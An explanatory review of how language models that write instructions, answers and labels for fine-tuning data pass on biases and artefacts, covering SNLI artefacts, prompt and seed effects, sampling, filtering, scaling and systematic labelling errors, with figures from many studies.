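# Annotation bias in fine-tuning data generated by language models, and its effects across domains

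## Instruction data written by language models, and what annotation bias means

Annotation bias in generated fine-tuning data is a regular pattern, unrelated to the task, that one language model leaves in the instructions, answers or labels it writes and that another model can learn. The pattern may be an overused word, a recurring mistake or a stereotype. It matters because language models now write much of the data that developers use to turn base models into assistants. A base model has only learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The model that writes the data is the generator (many papers say "teacher"), and the base model that learns from it is the student.

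### Instruction data and the training loss

Instruction data consists of pairs of prompts and desired answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on an open NVIDIA model, illustrates its format with a prompt that asks for a paragraph about San Francisco. The answer places the city on the northern coast of California and calls it "vibrant and iconic". The prompt did not call for the word "vibrant", but a student model trained on this pair learns it along with the geography.

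The training step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model practises reproducing given answers to given prompts. Let *x* be the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₜ the tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer that is *T* tokens long. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write the standard loss, averaged over all pairs in the dataset, as

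$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, assigns to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. Suppose the three tokens of an answer get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to a loss of 2.30. Training lowers the loss by raising the three probabilities. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that logarithms are used for convenience, because they can be added, which avoids multiplying many small probabilities into a number too small to work with.

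The loss is summed over the answer's tokens only. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) describes a mask that excludes the prompt's tokens from the loss, so that they serve only as context. The student therefore learns to answer prompts but not to write them.

The loss treats each token in the answer as the only correct choice at its position. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the probability the student gives that token minus a target, which is 1 for the token in the data and 0 for all others. Suppose the data contains "vibrant", but "lively" would also have fit. If the student gives "vibrant" a probability of 0.1 and "lively" 0.2, the update pushes "vibrant" up with a weight of 0.9 and "lively" down with a weight of 0.2. The formula is the same for tokens that carry the content and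 tokens that reflect the generator's habits.

The formula stays the same when a model supplies the answers. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes keeping the original prompts, replacing the dataset's answers with the generator's, and training on those as if they were correct. The generator ran once per dataset, and student models of several sizes trained on the result, so any quirk in that single pass was in the training data for all of them.

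### Why models write the data

Developers use language models to generate instruction data mainly to save money, and secondarily to save time. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) attributes the shift towards generated data to the high cost of building instruction sets by hand, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that human annotation can be slow. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes synthetic data as a once-niche technique that is now a core part of post-training. It also warns that such data tends to lack diversity and to inherit errors, even when it starts from human-written seeds.

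People could not write instruction data by hand at the current volumes. *FineInstructions* (2026) presents a method that turns web documents into billions of instruction–answer pairs, using about 18 million templates drawn from real user queries. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues took roughly 165,000 coding prompts, originally from programming competition sites such as Codeforces. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the solutions, and the training set includes 4.2 million of its reasoning traces. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote 2.7 million science answers and 4.9 million chat answers for Nemotron-Cascade 2. Any pattern typical of GPT-OSS-120B's answers can therefore enter the training data for code, science and conversation.

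Developers also reuse one another's generated data. *Motif 3* (2026) draws its fine-tuning corpus mainly from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets, and *EngGPT2* (2026) uses an NVIDIA instruction set written by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Other developers generate data with their own models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an earlier version of Beam produced the examples for one fine-tuning stage, and the developers then filtered them for correctness and quality. For the later reinforcement learning stage, they also bought vendor tasks, which they describe as good, difficult and expensive.

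### Artefacts in data that people wrote

"Annotation" covers both labelling an item and writing one. Researchers first studied its biases in datasets made by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. The best-known case is natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), researchers showed workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each type.

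In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises that should be needed to determine the labels. The classifier labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

The workers had taken shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they often negated it. To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause, and to write an entailed one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Length also varied with the label. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) reported that 99.7% of the SNLI training hypotheses containing "Nobody" were labelled contradiction. For "cats" the share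 was 93.4%, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Features like these, which predict the label in one dataset but have no bearing on the task, are called artefacts.

To test whether models that see both sentences also rely on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set by whether their premise-blind classifier had answered correctly. The best of three strong models of the time scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that full models do rely on the cues, but the second group may be harder for other reasons too.

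A retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues is better evidence. They removed SNLI training examples that contained telltale phrases, then compared training on the remaining data with training on a random subset of the same size and label mix. For one classifier, removing those examples raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5% on test examples whose phrases pointed to the wrong label. Accuracy fell from 96.9% to 86.4% on examples whose phrases pointed to the right label, as one would expect if the classifier had relied heavily on the phrases there.

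Gururangan and colleagues stress that artefacts do not make any particular example incorrect. For instance, "Nobody is outside" does contradict a caption about a crowd in a park. The problem is in the distribution of examples, so a filter that checks each example for correctness cannot detect it, whether a person or a model wrote the examples.

Researchers are still studying the old artefacts, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody" and "never" among SNLI's cues for contradiction. Dataset builders now routinely run the premise-blind test. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, passes it because models that saw only the hypothesis scored between 21 and 29 on the F1 measure of accuracy, below the 33.3 of random guessing. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language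 Inference* (2024) found artefacts in model-written hypotheses as well as human-written ones.

### Patterns copied from the instructions

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the instructions given to workers who write benchmark data. They examined 14 language-understanding benchmarks, most of them for question answering, and manually identified the most frequent word pattern among the examples in each set of instructions. On average, 72.7% of the instruction examples shared that pattern, as did 60.5% of the data the workers then wrote. In Quoref, which tests whether a model can track who or what a text refers to, 36% of the instruction examples used "What is the name" or a close variant, as did nearly 60% of the collected questions.

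Parmar and colleagues tested whether the pattern simply reflects how people ask such questions. Ten graduate students in language processing wrote questions with and without sample questions in the instructions. For questions about how long events last, "how long" appeared in 68% of those written after seeing samples and 38% of those written without. For Quoref's task, the corresponding shares were 32% and 8%. The group was small, but the differences are large, and only the samples changed between the two conditions. The result bears directly on generated data because a generator's prompt often contains a few examples too.

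For seven of the benchmarks, the researchers then trained models only on examples with the dominant pattern and tested them on examples with and without it. When the pattern was absent, the average F1 score fell from 55.9 to 42.2 for the smaller models and from 54.5 to 50.0 for the larger ones. This comparison somewhat favors the larger models, because the smaller models' average includes DROP, a numerical reasoning benchmark on which a separate model's score fell from 75.7 to 31.8. Without DROP, the smaller models lose about 16% of their score and the larger ones about 8%.

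With the full training data the gaps shrink but mostly remain:

| Model family | Size | F1 with the pattern | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | base | 56.4 | 52.4 |
| T5 | large | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| BART | base | 46.9 | 42.0 |
| BART | large | 47.0 | 42.1 |

(The first row again includes the separate model for DROP, which here did slightly better without the pattern.) Parmar and colleagues conclude that large models are generally less sensitive to the bias. That is true of T5, but the two BART models show the same gap when trained on the full data. Since about 62% of test examples contain the pattern, a benchmark's overall score is weighted towards the easier examples and overstates how well a model handles the task in general.

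### Three things called bias

*Bias in, Bias out* (Cui, Huang and Adel, 2025) classifies annotation bias by whether it comes from the instructions, the annotator, or the cultural context. Classifying it by what is wrong with the data is more helpful for tracing a bias from the model that generated the data to the student model trained on it, because the word "bias" covers three different faults.

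**Artefacts of wording** are surface features that predict the label, even when the labels are right and the sentences harmless. The standard example is the word "nobody" in SNLI.

**Labels can be wrong in a predictable direction.** *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that crowdworkers disproportionately labelled tweets in African American English as offensive. Some phrases that sound rude to outsiders are ordinary in that dialect. A classifier trained on one such corpus flagged 46.3% of the dialect's non-offensive tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. When the researchers told a new set of workers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the share of African American English tweets they judged offensive to someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. Some of those workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced,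 but the drop suggests that missing context caused part of the original bias.

Random errors do less harm of this kind. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the correct label is still the most probable one for every kind of tweet, and a model that fits the data well will usually choose it. But if the errors are all in tweets written in one dialect, a model that fits the data well will reproduce them.

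**Social bias** is a difference in how a text or a model describes or treats groups of people. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, found it in SNLI, which is also full of artefacts. They looked for words that workers used more often than chance would predict when responding to captions that mentioned a given group. These words included "gossip" and "husbands" for captions about women, and "supervisors" and "engineers" for captions about men. One worker, asked to contradict a caption about an African American man looking at meat on a rack, wrote that a black man was in jail. The sentence is correctly labelled as a contradiction, so relabelling would not remove the stereotype.

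The tweet study is a borderline case, because its errors affect a particular social group and the resulting classifier treats that group worse. But the fault in the data is wrong labels, and better labels would fix it.

### Task and domain

A task is what a model must do with its input, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, translating, or answering a question. A domain is the subject or source of the text, such as photo captions, medical notes or competition mathematics. Developers use "domain" more loosely. Yang and colleagues, for example, count mathematics, coding and science as domains, along with multi-turn dialogue and instruction following, which are closer to tasks. Data is out-of-domain when its subject, source or task differs from that of the training data, and it matters which of these differs.

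MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that covers many genres, has one test set from the genres in its training data and another from different genres. The premise-blind classifier of Gururangan and colleagues scored 53.9% on the first and 52.3% on the second, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. Crowdworkers wrote both sets under the same protocol, and the cues left by their shortcuts predicted the labels almost as well in the new genres. Other artefacts are tied to their domain. For example, "outdoors" is a strong sign of entailment in SNLI, whose premises describe personal photos, but is not among MultiNLI's top cues.

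## How bias enters the instructions and answers a model writes

When people write a dataset, bias comes from the instructions and from the people who follow them. Bias can enter a generated dataset at more points, because its developers pick seed examples, write a prompt, sample many outputs, have the generator answer its own questions and filter the results. Each step makes some kinds of text more common, and some discard material that no later step restores.

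The *Self-Instruct* pipeline (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write 52,445 instructions, then fine-tuned the same model on them. *DS²-INSTRUCT* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) generates data for one specialised domain at a time, such as finance or medicine, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

| Step | Self-Instruct | DS²-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 175 human-written tasks | A task description, from which the generator lists 50 keywords |
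| Prompt | Eight sample instructions, six of them human-written | One or two keywords and a type of thinking, such as recall or evaluation |
| Answers | One per input | Five per question; the most common one wins |
| Filter | Drops near-copies, malformed items and some keywords | Drops questions on which fewer than three of the five answers agree |

### Seed examples

Wang and his labmates wrote the 175 seed tasks themselves. Each prompt included six of them and two instructions that GPT-3 had written earlier, so some of the model's own patterns were fed back into later prompts. The generated instructions cover many kinds of task, but unevenly. At most 80 verb-object pairs account for 14% of all the instructions, and for over a quarter of those in which a parser could find such a pair.

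Parmar and colleagues found that people copy the patterns in the sample questions they see, and language models do the same. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) reports that when prompts contained skewed example records about criminal reoffending, the generated records became more skewed as the share of biased examples rose. This happened even when the prompt asked only for realistic samples, without telling the model to mirror the examples. F1 scores for two of the models, Mistral-7B and Granite-8B, stayed stable throughout, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the change.

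A seed can also be the opening of a text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), the generator continues human-written biographies from their first 5 to 50 tokens. It writes more of the biography when the opening is shorter.

DS²-Instruct uses no human seed examples. Its generator lists 50 core keywords for the task, then adds more basic and more advanced concepts over 100 rounds. A search through a collection of human-written documents supplies further keywords. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour well-documented topics over new or niche ones. Without seeds, the choice of topics depends on the generator and the document collection instead of the preferences of a few researchers.

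### The prompt

The generator fills in whatever a prompt leaves open, usually with something common. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) measured this with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*. They generated training data for classifiers that sort news articles, Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and StackExchange questions into 23 to 50 topics. For news, their simple prompt asked for a *New York Times* article on a given topic. A second prompt also specified a subtopic, length, writing style and continent, which they drew at random for each article.

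With the simple prompt, 68.01% of the generated articles concerned North America and 0.69% Africa. These are estimates from a location classifier, which agreed with human readers on 82% of a sample of 100 articles. Real *New York Times* articles are also heavily skewed towards North America, so not all of the skew comes from the generator. Articles about tennis show the generator's own bias more clearly. The real ones concerned North America much more often than Oceania, but the generated ones concerned Oceania more often.

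Including attributes in the prompts spread the articles fairly evenly over six continents, and ChatGPT followed the requested location in 96% of the cases the researchers checked. But an even spread is also a choice, and it does not match the geographic spread of articles in the real newspaper.

The attributes also made ChatGPT's texts on the same topic less alike, changing what it wrote about much more than the words it used. On a similarity scale where higher means more alike, pairs of Reddit posts on one topic averaged 0.818 with simple prompts, 0.474 with attributes and 0.261 in the real data. In the news data, vocabulary grew only from 20,600 distinct words with simple prompts to 21,400 with attributes, compared with 70,800 in the real articles.

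Yu and colleagues then trained the same small classifier on each dataset and tested it on real texts:

| Training data | News | Amazon | Reddit | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts | 75.5% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 42.9% |
| Prompts with attributes | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.3% | 49.0% |
| Real texts | 83.8% | 82.2% | 84.2% | 67.6% |

Prompts with attributes matched or beat simple prompts on all four datasets with 5% as much spent on ChatGPT queries. Each news article cost about 38% more to generate, but the classifier needed far fewer of them.

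These gains can't be credited to regional balance alone, because subtopic, length and style also varied. When the researchers fixed one attribute and left the others random, accuracy usually fell. Attributes can also introduce errors. ChatGPT proposed many of the values, and some fitted more than one topic. For example, "effect of trade tariffs on manufacturing companies" could describe an article on the economy or on international business. Accuracy on Amazon reviews was 61.7% when the researchers left such ambiguous values in and 66.1% when they removed them.

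Repeating the same requirement in every prompt makes the data less diverse. In *Invent a Dataset*, Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026) asked five current models for datasets of up to 20,000 examples, with and without fixed requirements such as multiple-choice format or a particular data format. The requirements reduced the diversity of meaning in the data by 15% to 22%, depending on the model. The researchers work for Adaption, which sells a rival generation system, so they benefit if direct prompting performs poorly. Still, their result is consistent with Yu's finding that varying a constraint from prompt to prompt makes the data more diverse.

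DS²-Instruct varies its prompts by combining keywords with the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. In finance, its instructions contained 5,706 distinct verb–noun pairs, compared with 505 for a version of Self-Instruct with finance seeds. Both datasets had roughly 15,000 pairs in total, so the comparison is fair. In competition mathematics, the count was 1,630 against 68, but the DS²-Instruct data contained far more pairs overall and was very uneven. The mean and spread that Xu and colleagues report imply that at least one pair occurred more than 3,500 times.

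### Sampling

A generator assigns a probability to every possible next token and then draws one. The temperature *T* controls how closely the draw follows those probabilities. If option *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, sampling at temperature *T* draws it with probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives three equally good words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 keeps those probabilities. At 0.7, which DS²-Instruct uses for its answers, they become 57%, 28% and 15%. At 0.2, they become 92%, 7% and 1%. In a thousand answers, the third word would then appear about 9 times instead of 200, and a student model would be trained mostly on the generator's most probable word.

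Raising the temperature does little to fix this. When Yu and colleagues raised it from 1 to 2 for simple news prompts, the classifier's accuracy rose only from 76.0% to 76.6%. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) reports that output modelled on existing text often lacks diversity even at high randomness. Lingo and Chhajer's explanation, in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), is that temperature changes the choice of words but has little effect on the choice of ideas.

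Lingo and Chhajer also measured repetition when each request starts from a blank conversation. They asked GPT-5-mini 200 times for a batch of five exam questions. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50 batches. The figure was 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so the amount of repetition depends heavily on the subject.

Larger models have the same problem. Singh and colleagues found that asking for one medical question at a time produced a dataset with almost no diversity. Asking for as many as possible in one response worked best, presumably because the model can then take its earlier questions into account. Even so, 6% to 19% of the prompts in random samples of 2,000 were exact duplicates. The share would be higher in a full set of 20,000, since a small sample misses many matches. Different models also converge on the same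 topics. For example, the sample questions for Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, which come from different companies, both ask how doctors diagnose hypertension.

### Writing the answers

For tasks with a fixed set of labels, the order in which a model writes inputs and labels affects the bias in the data. Self-Instruct at first had GPT-3 write an input and then label it. For a task about detecting grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences, so one label dominated. For fixed-label tasks, Wang and colleagues then had GPT-3 list the possible labels first and write an input for each. That gives every label some examples, but SNLI's workers also wrote their hypotheses to fit given labels, which led them to use words that gave the label away.

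The outputs were the weakest part of the data. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and judged 92% of the instructions valid, 79% of the inputs appropriate and 58% of the outputs acceptable. 54% of the examples passed all three checks. To see how much the outputs mattered, Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and inputs and had a better model, a later version of InstructGPT, write new outputs. The student trained on these did 10% better in human ratings.

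Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, looked for the same kinds of fault in four generated datasets: Self-Instruct, Unnatural Instructions, a cleaned version of Alpaca, and GPT-4-LLM. They checked 200 examples from each and distinguished four types of error:

- **Incomprehensible instruction.** The task is to describe a photo, but there is no photo. The answer is an apology from "an AI language model".
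- **Inconsistent input.** The task is to find sentences that refute a statement, but the input contains only the statement.
- **Inconsistent output.** The task asks which countries share a border, with one country per line. The answer is "(a)".
- **Incorrect output.** Someone's keys sit on top of a car while they go swimming. The answer says this could not happen.

Error rates were close to 50% for Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions. Errors were more common in closed questions, which have a specific right answer, than in open ones such as creative tasks. A student model therefore gets its least reliable training data on the questions where precision matters most. Das and colleagues also report that the models tended to give a wrong answer rather than express uncertainty.

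They then fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 examples from each of two generated and two human-written datasets. They did this three times per dataset with different random samples. The table gives the average similarity between the student's answers and the reference answers on two collections of test instructions, where higher is better:

| Training data | Written by | FLAN 2021 | Instructions in the Wild |
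|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | 0.339 | 0.424 |
| Cleaned Alpaca | Model | 0.304 | 0.638 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | People | 0.229 | 0.281 |
| Self-Instruct | Model | 0.132 | 0.244 |

Das and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that human-written data works better at equal size. Cleaned Alpaca beat one of the human datasets on FLAN and both on Instructions in the Wild. Only Self-Instruct did clearly badly. The choice of dataset mattered at least as much as whether a person or a model wrote it.

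Their second experiment is better evidence that errors do harm, because it varied only the errors. The researchers made half of the answers in a training set wrong, for example by swapping "True" for "False" or replacing a number with a random one. The student trained on the damaged version of Super-NaturalInstructions did worse than the one trained on the original.

### Filtering

Self-Instruct accepts a new instruction only if its word overlap with every existing one (measured by ROUGE-L) is below 0.7. This removes instructions with similar wording, but not those that express the same idea in different words. Lingo and Chhajer give the example of "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", which describe the same idea but share no words. Self-Instruct also drops instructions with words such as "image", "picture" and "graph", because GPT-3 could not process images. This filter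 presumably removes questions about graph theory too.

DS²-Instruct filters by agreement. The generator answers each question five times, and the question stays if at least three answers match. Xu and colleagues reason that a model is unlikely to make the same mistake repeatedly. That holds for random slips, but not for a systematic error. Suppose the generator gives the same wrong answer to a certain type of question 80% of the time and the right answer otherwise. The wrong answer then wins the vote 94% of the time:

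$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2+\binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2+0.8^5\approx 0.94$$

So the vote would make a systematic error more common in the data than in the generator's individual answers. If the generator were wrong only 20% of the time, the same vote would cut the errors to 6%. The filter should therefore raise average quality, and it seems to work. One of the researchers judged 91% of the answers valid for school mathematics and 95% for medicine. But the remaining errors are more likely to be ones the generator makes consistently.

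Agreement filters also lose questions on which the generator is unsure, including some that are merely hard. In *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) normally kept only answers a second model had matched to a known correct answer, and dropped questions that yielded too few correct answers. When they switched the check off for physics, the share of wrong answers rose from 3.3% to 43.2%, yet the student's best score rose by 0.3 percentage points. When they skipped the check but kept the question set the same, 15.4% of the answers were wrong and the score fell by 0.5 points. The differences are small, but they suggest that losing questions to the filter hurt the student about as much as having more correct answers helped it.

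### More data from the same seeds

A developer who finds gaps in a dataset might generate more data, but in Self-Instruct the student's ratings almost stopped improving after 16,000 instructions. Guo and colleagues studied two ways to enlarge a dataset. *Fixed-source synthesis* generates more data from the same seed questions with the same generator. *Source expansion* adds new real questions or changes the generator.

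In one experiment, a generator wrote up to 32 correct answers to each of about 1,800 mathematics questions and 2,000 physics questions. Training on more answers per question improved the student's accuracy, but the gains shrank. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the generator and Llama-3.1-8B as the student, accuracy in mathematics was 29.3% with one answer per question, 31.8% with two, 36.7% with 16 and 38.6% with 32. The second answer added 2.5 points, more than the 1.9 points added by the last 16 combined.

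Guo and colleagues explain this with a simple model of coverage. Let *q* be the chance that one round of answers, one for each question, demonstrates a given skill. The chance that the skill is still missing after *r* rounds is (1 − *q*)ʳ. A skill with *q* = 0.5 is missing only 6% of the time after four rounds. With *q* = 0.01, it is still missing 72% of the time after 32 rounds, and with *q* = 0 it never appears. If rare skills are numerous enough, in the sense that their frequencies follow a power law, accuracy should follow

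$$P(r) \approx P_\infty - A\,r^{-\alpha}$$

where *P*∞ is the ceiling that the source allows, and *A* and α describe how far below it accuracy starts and how quickly it approaches. Fitted to the results for up to 16 answers, the formula predicted those for 32 with an average error of 0.45 percentage points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, was off by 0.54 points. So the diminishing returns are well established, but the existence of a ceiling rests more on the argument than on the fit.

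For large datasets, adding new real questions worked better than adding more answers to the same questions. The researchers compared datasets of equal size, some with many questions and few answers to each, others with few questions and many answers to each. In physics, using all the questions gave better results at every size. In mathematics, it made no difference for small datasets but gave better results for large ones. A test on a mixed set of science questions, with up to 320,000 examples, gave the same result.

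The questions that the generator, DeepSeek-V3.1, derived from the existing seeds did not have this advantage. It wrote new questions until there were about four times as many as in the original set. At equal dataset size, student models learned more from extra answers to the original questions than from the new ones. Guo and colleagues also tried lower temperatures, a random persona for the generator, and selecting the most varied answers, but none gave a consistent gain. In physics, the personas made the answers more varied, but the student's best score fell by 0.8 points.

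This seems to conflict with the large gains that Yu and colleagues got from varied prompts, probably because the two studies varied different things. A persona changes how the generator answers an existing question, whereas the attributes used by Yu and colleagues added subtopics, places and product names that the simple prompt never mentioned, which is closer to adding new seeds. Guo and colleagues also measured only accuracy in mathematics and science, not wording or social bias. Still, generating more articles from the same simple prompt would not correct a skew like the one in the news data. Ten times as many articles would include about ten times as many on Africa, so their share would still be about 0.69%.

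## How bias enters the labels a model assigns

Developers also use language models to label text that people wrote. A model reads a tweet, an essay or an interview answer and returns a label such as "offensive" or a score from 0 to 2. The model doesn't change the text, so any bias it adds is in the labels. Developers train small classifiers on many of these labels and use some as answer keys for test sets.

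### Random and systematic errors

Labelling errors are random if nothing about the text predicts them, and systematic if they go in a consistent direction or are more common for some kinds of text than for others. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and random sampling of outputs as sources of random error. A model makes systematic errors if it regularly gives higher scores than people do or is less accurate on some groups' ways of writing.

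Random errors shrink a real difference between groups but don't reverse it. Suppose 40% of one group's posts and 20% of another's are offensive, and a model has a 15% chance of mislabeling any post. It will label 43% of the first group's posts and 29% of the second's as offensive. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14, but the first group still has the higher rate. Systematic errors can widen the gap, close it or reverse it.

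Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated this with 10,000 patient records. The task was to label whether a record mentions a side effect, and the labels were then used to estimate how much a new drug raises the risk. The true effect was 1.0 in log-odds.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
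| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators both gave worse estimates than the one with random errors, though the overestimate was only slightly worse. This would not show up in accuracy or in F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag) with recall (the share of deserving texts that get it). Both scores are calculated from counts of right and wrong labels, regardless of whose texts were mislabeled.

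Checking only the overall share of each label can miss errors that cancel out. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026), three open models with 7 billion parameters labeled 500 tweets, of which 43.0% were hate speech. Zephyr's estimate was exactly 43.0%, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others, or about 68 tweets each way. Mistral's estimate was 75.2% and Qwen2.5's was 70.6%.

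In an older case, a model made real errors that depended on who was speaking. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their children. ChatGPT's labels matched those of trained sociologists 90.9% of the time. But in the sociologists' labels, refugees were more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions. In ChatGPT's labels, that difference disappeared and a new one appeared between parents of sons and parents of daughters.

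### Errors that models share

Comparing a few models would expose most of their errors if each model's errors were unrelated to the others'. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) tested whether they are in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* They had GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and two Llama models use five different prompts to label 2,459 YouTube replies that people had coded for qualities such as incivility and rationality. For rationality, most of the 20 combinations of model and prompt matched the human label on 84% or 85% of replies, yet all but four gave a significantly different estimate of how many replies were rational than the human labels did.

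The researchers then simulated sets of 20 annotators, each 85% accurate and erring independently. All 20 such annotators would match the human label on only 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, of replies, but the real models all matched it on about 20%. At least 13 of the 20 simulated annotators matched the human label on nearly every reply, while at least 13 of the real models did so on only about 80%. The models were therefore right or wrong on the same replies more often than they would be if they erred independently.

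Easy replies could explain part of this, so another simulation added random errors only to the replies that the models had not all labeled correctly. It still didn't fit. The simulation that fit best started from the label most models chose, instead of the human label, and again added random errors only to the harder replies. Stolwijk and colleagues conclude that the models agree more with each other than with people on the harder 80% of replies.

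The 20 annotators are only four models, though, and three of the prompts are rewordings of a fourth, so some of the agreement is between outputs of the same model. A mistaken human label would also look like an error that all the models share. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies themselves and had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label the same texts. The recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the models disagreed mostly on texts that people also disagreed on. Much of what looks like model error against a single human label is therefore probably ambiguity. But an agreement rate, like accuracy, doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements lean one way.

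Developers normally try several models and keep the one with the highest F1. To see whether this reduces bias, Stolwijk and colleagues correlated each model's labels with whether the reply was to a satire video or ordinary news. They measured bias as the difference between this correlation and the same correlation in the human labels. Across all the concepts, F1 and bias were not significantly related. Within single concepts, including rationality, bias even seemed to rise with F1.

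The measure may partly explain that last result. For rationality, the correlation in the human labels was not distinguishable from zero, and random errors pull any correlation towards zero, so a careless annotator would look unbiased. One combination that was right only 45% of the time was among the few that matched the human result. The safer conclusion is that a high F1 is not evidence of low bias. Yang and Wang found something similar when eight models scored essays from a trial of a school literacy programme. The model that came closest to the human estimate of the programme's effect had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, lower than the 0.73 of the most highly correlated model.

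### Leaning towards the majority opinion

On subjective questions there may be no single right label. If 70% of people find a post offensive, a model that always gives the most likely answer will label it offensive every time, and the view of the other 30% disappears from the dataset. Das and colleagues looked for this loss of minority views in four datasets that record each person's label separately. Two cover offensive or hateful posts, one covers sentiment, and one covers how widely people share a moral judgement. The researchers told GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and three other models to answer as a range of crowdworkers, and ran each model at five sampling settings.

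GPT-3.5 matched the majority's labels most often and the minority's least often. Its answers also varied less than people's did. Some of that uniformity comes from the design, because changing one model's sampling settings doesn't reproduce the variation between different people. The models did not always lean towards the majority, though. In one dataset, when they disagreed with people who had called a post "not offensive", they mostly chose "offensive" rather than "maybe". For the sentence "I just think life is hard enough without being gay on top of it", one person chose "not offensive", two chose "maybe", and GPT-3.5 chose "offensive" all five times.

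Das and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on the models' labels, with a separate output for each simulated annotator. In the sentiment and moral judgement data, labels that were already common became more common in the classifier's predictions, and some minority opinions vanished. The language models produced the initial skew, but the classifier may have caused some of the increase, because classifiers often over-predict common labels regardless of who supplied them.

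### When the model has its own definition

Labels also go wrong when the model applies a different definition of a term from the one the developer intended. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of "you are awful at this". The comment may count as toxic in an online game because it insults another player, but not as hate speech under a definition that requires an attack on a protected group.

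*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), by the same Caltech researchers, tested nine models on five main toxicity datasets with different definitions. Each model explained in its own words what makes content toxic, and the study measured how close in meaning that explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). Memorisation of the texts, measured in three ways, was not associated with higher accuracy. The evidence is only correlational, and a generally better model might both explain toxicity more conventionally and label more accurately.

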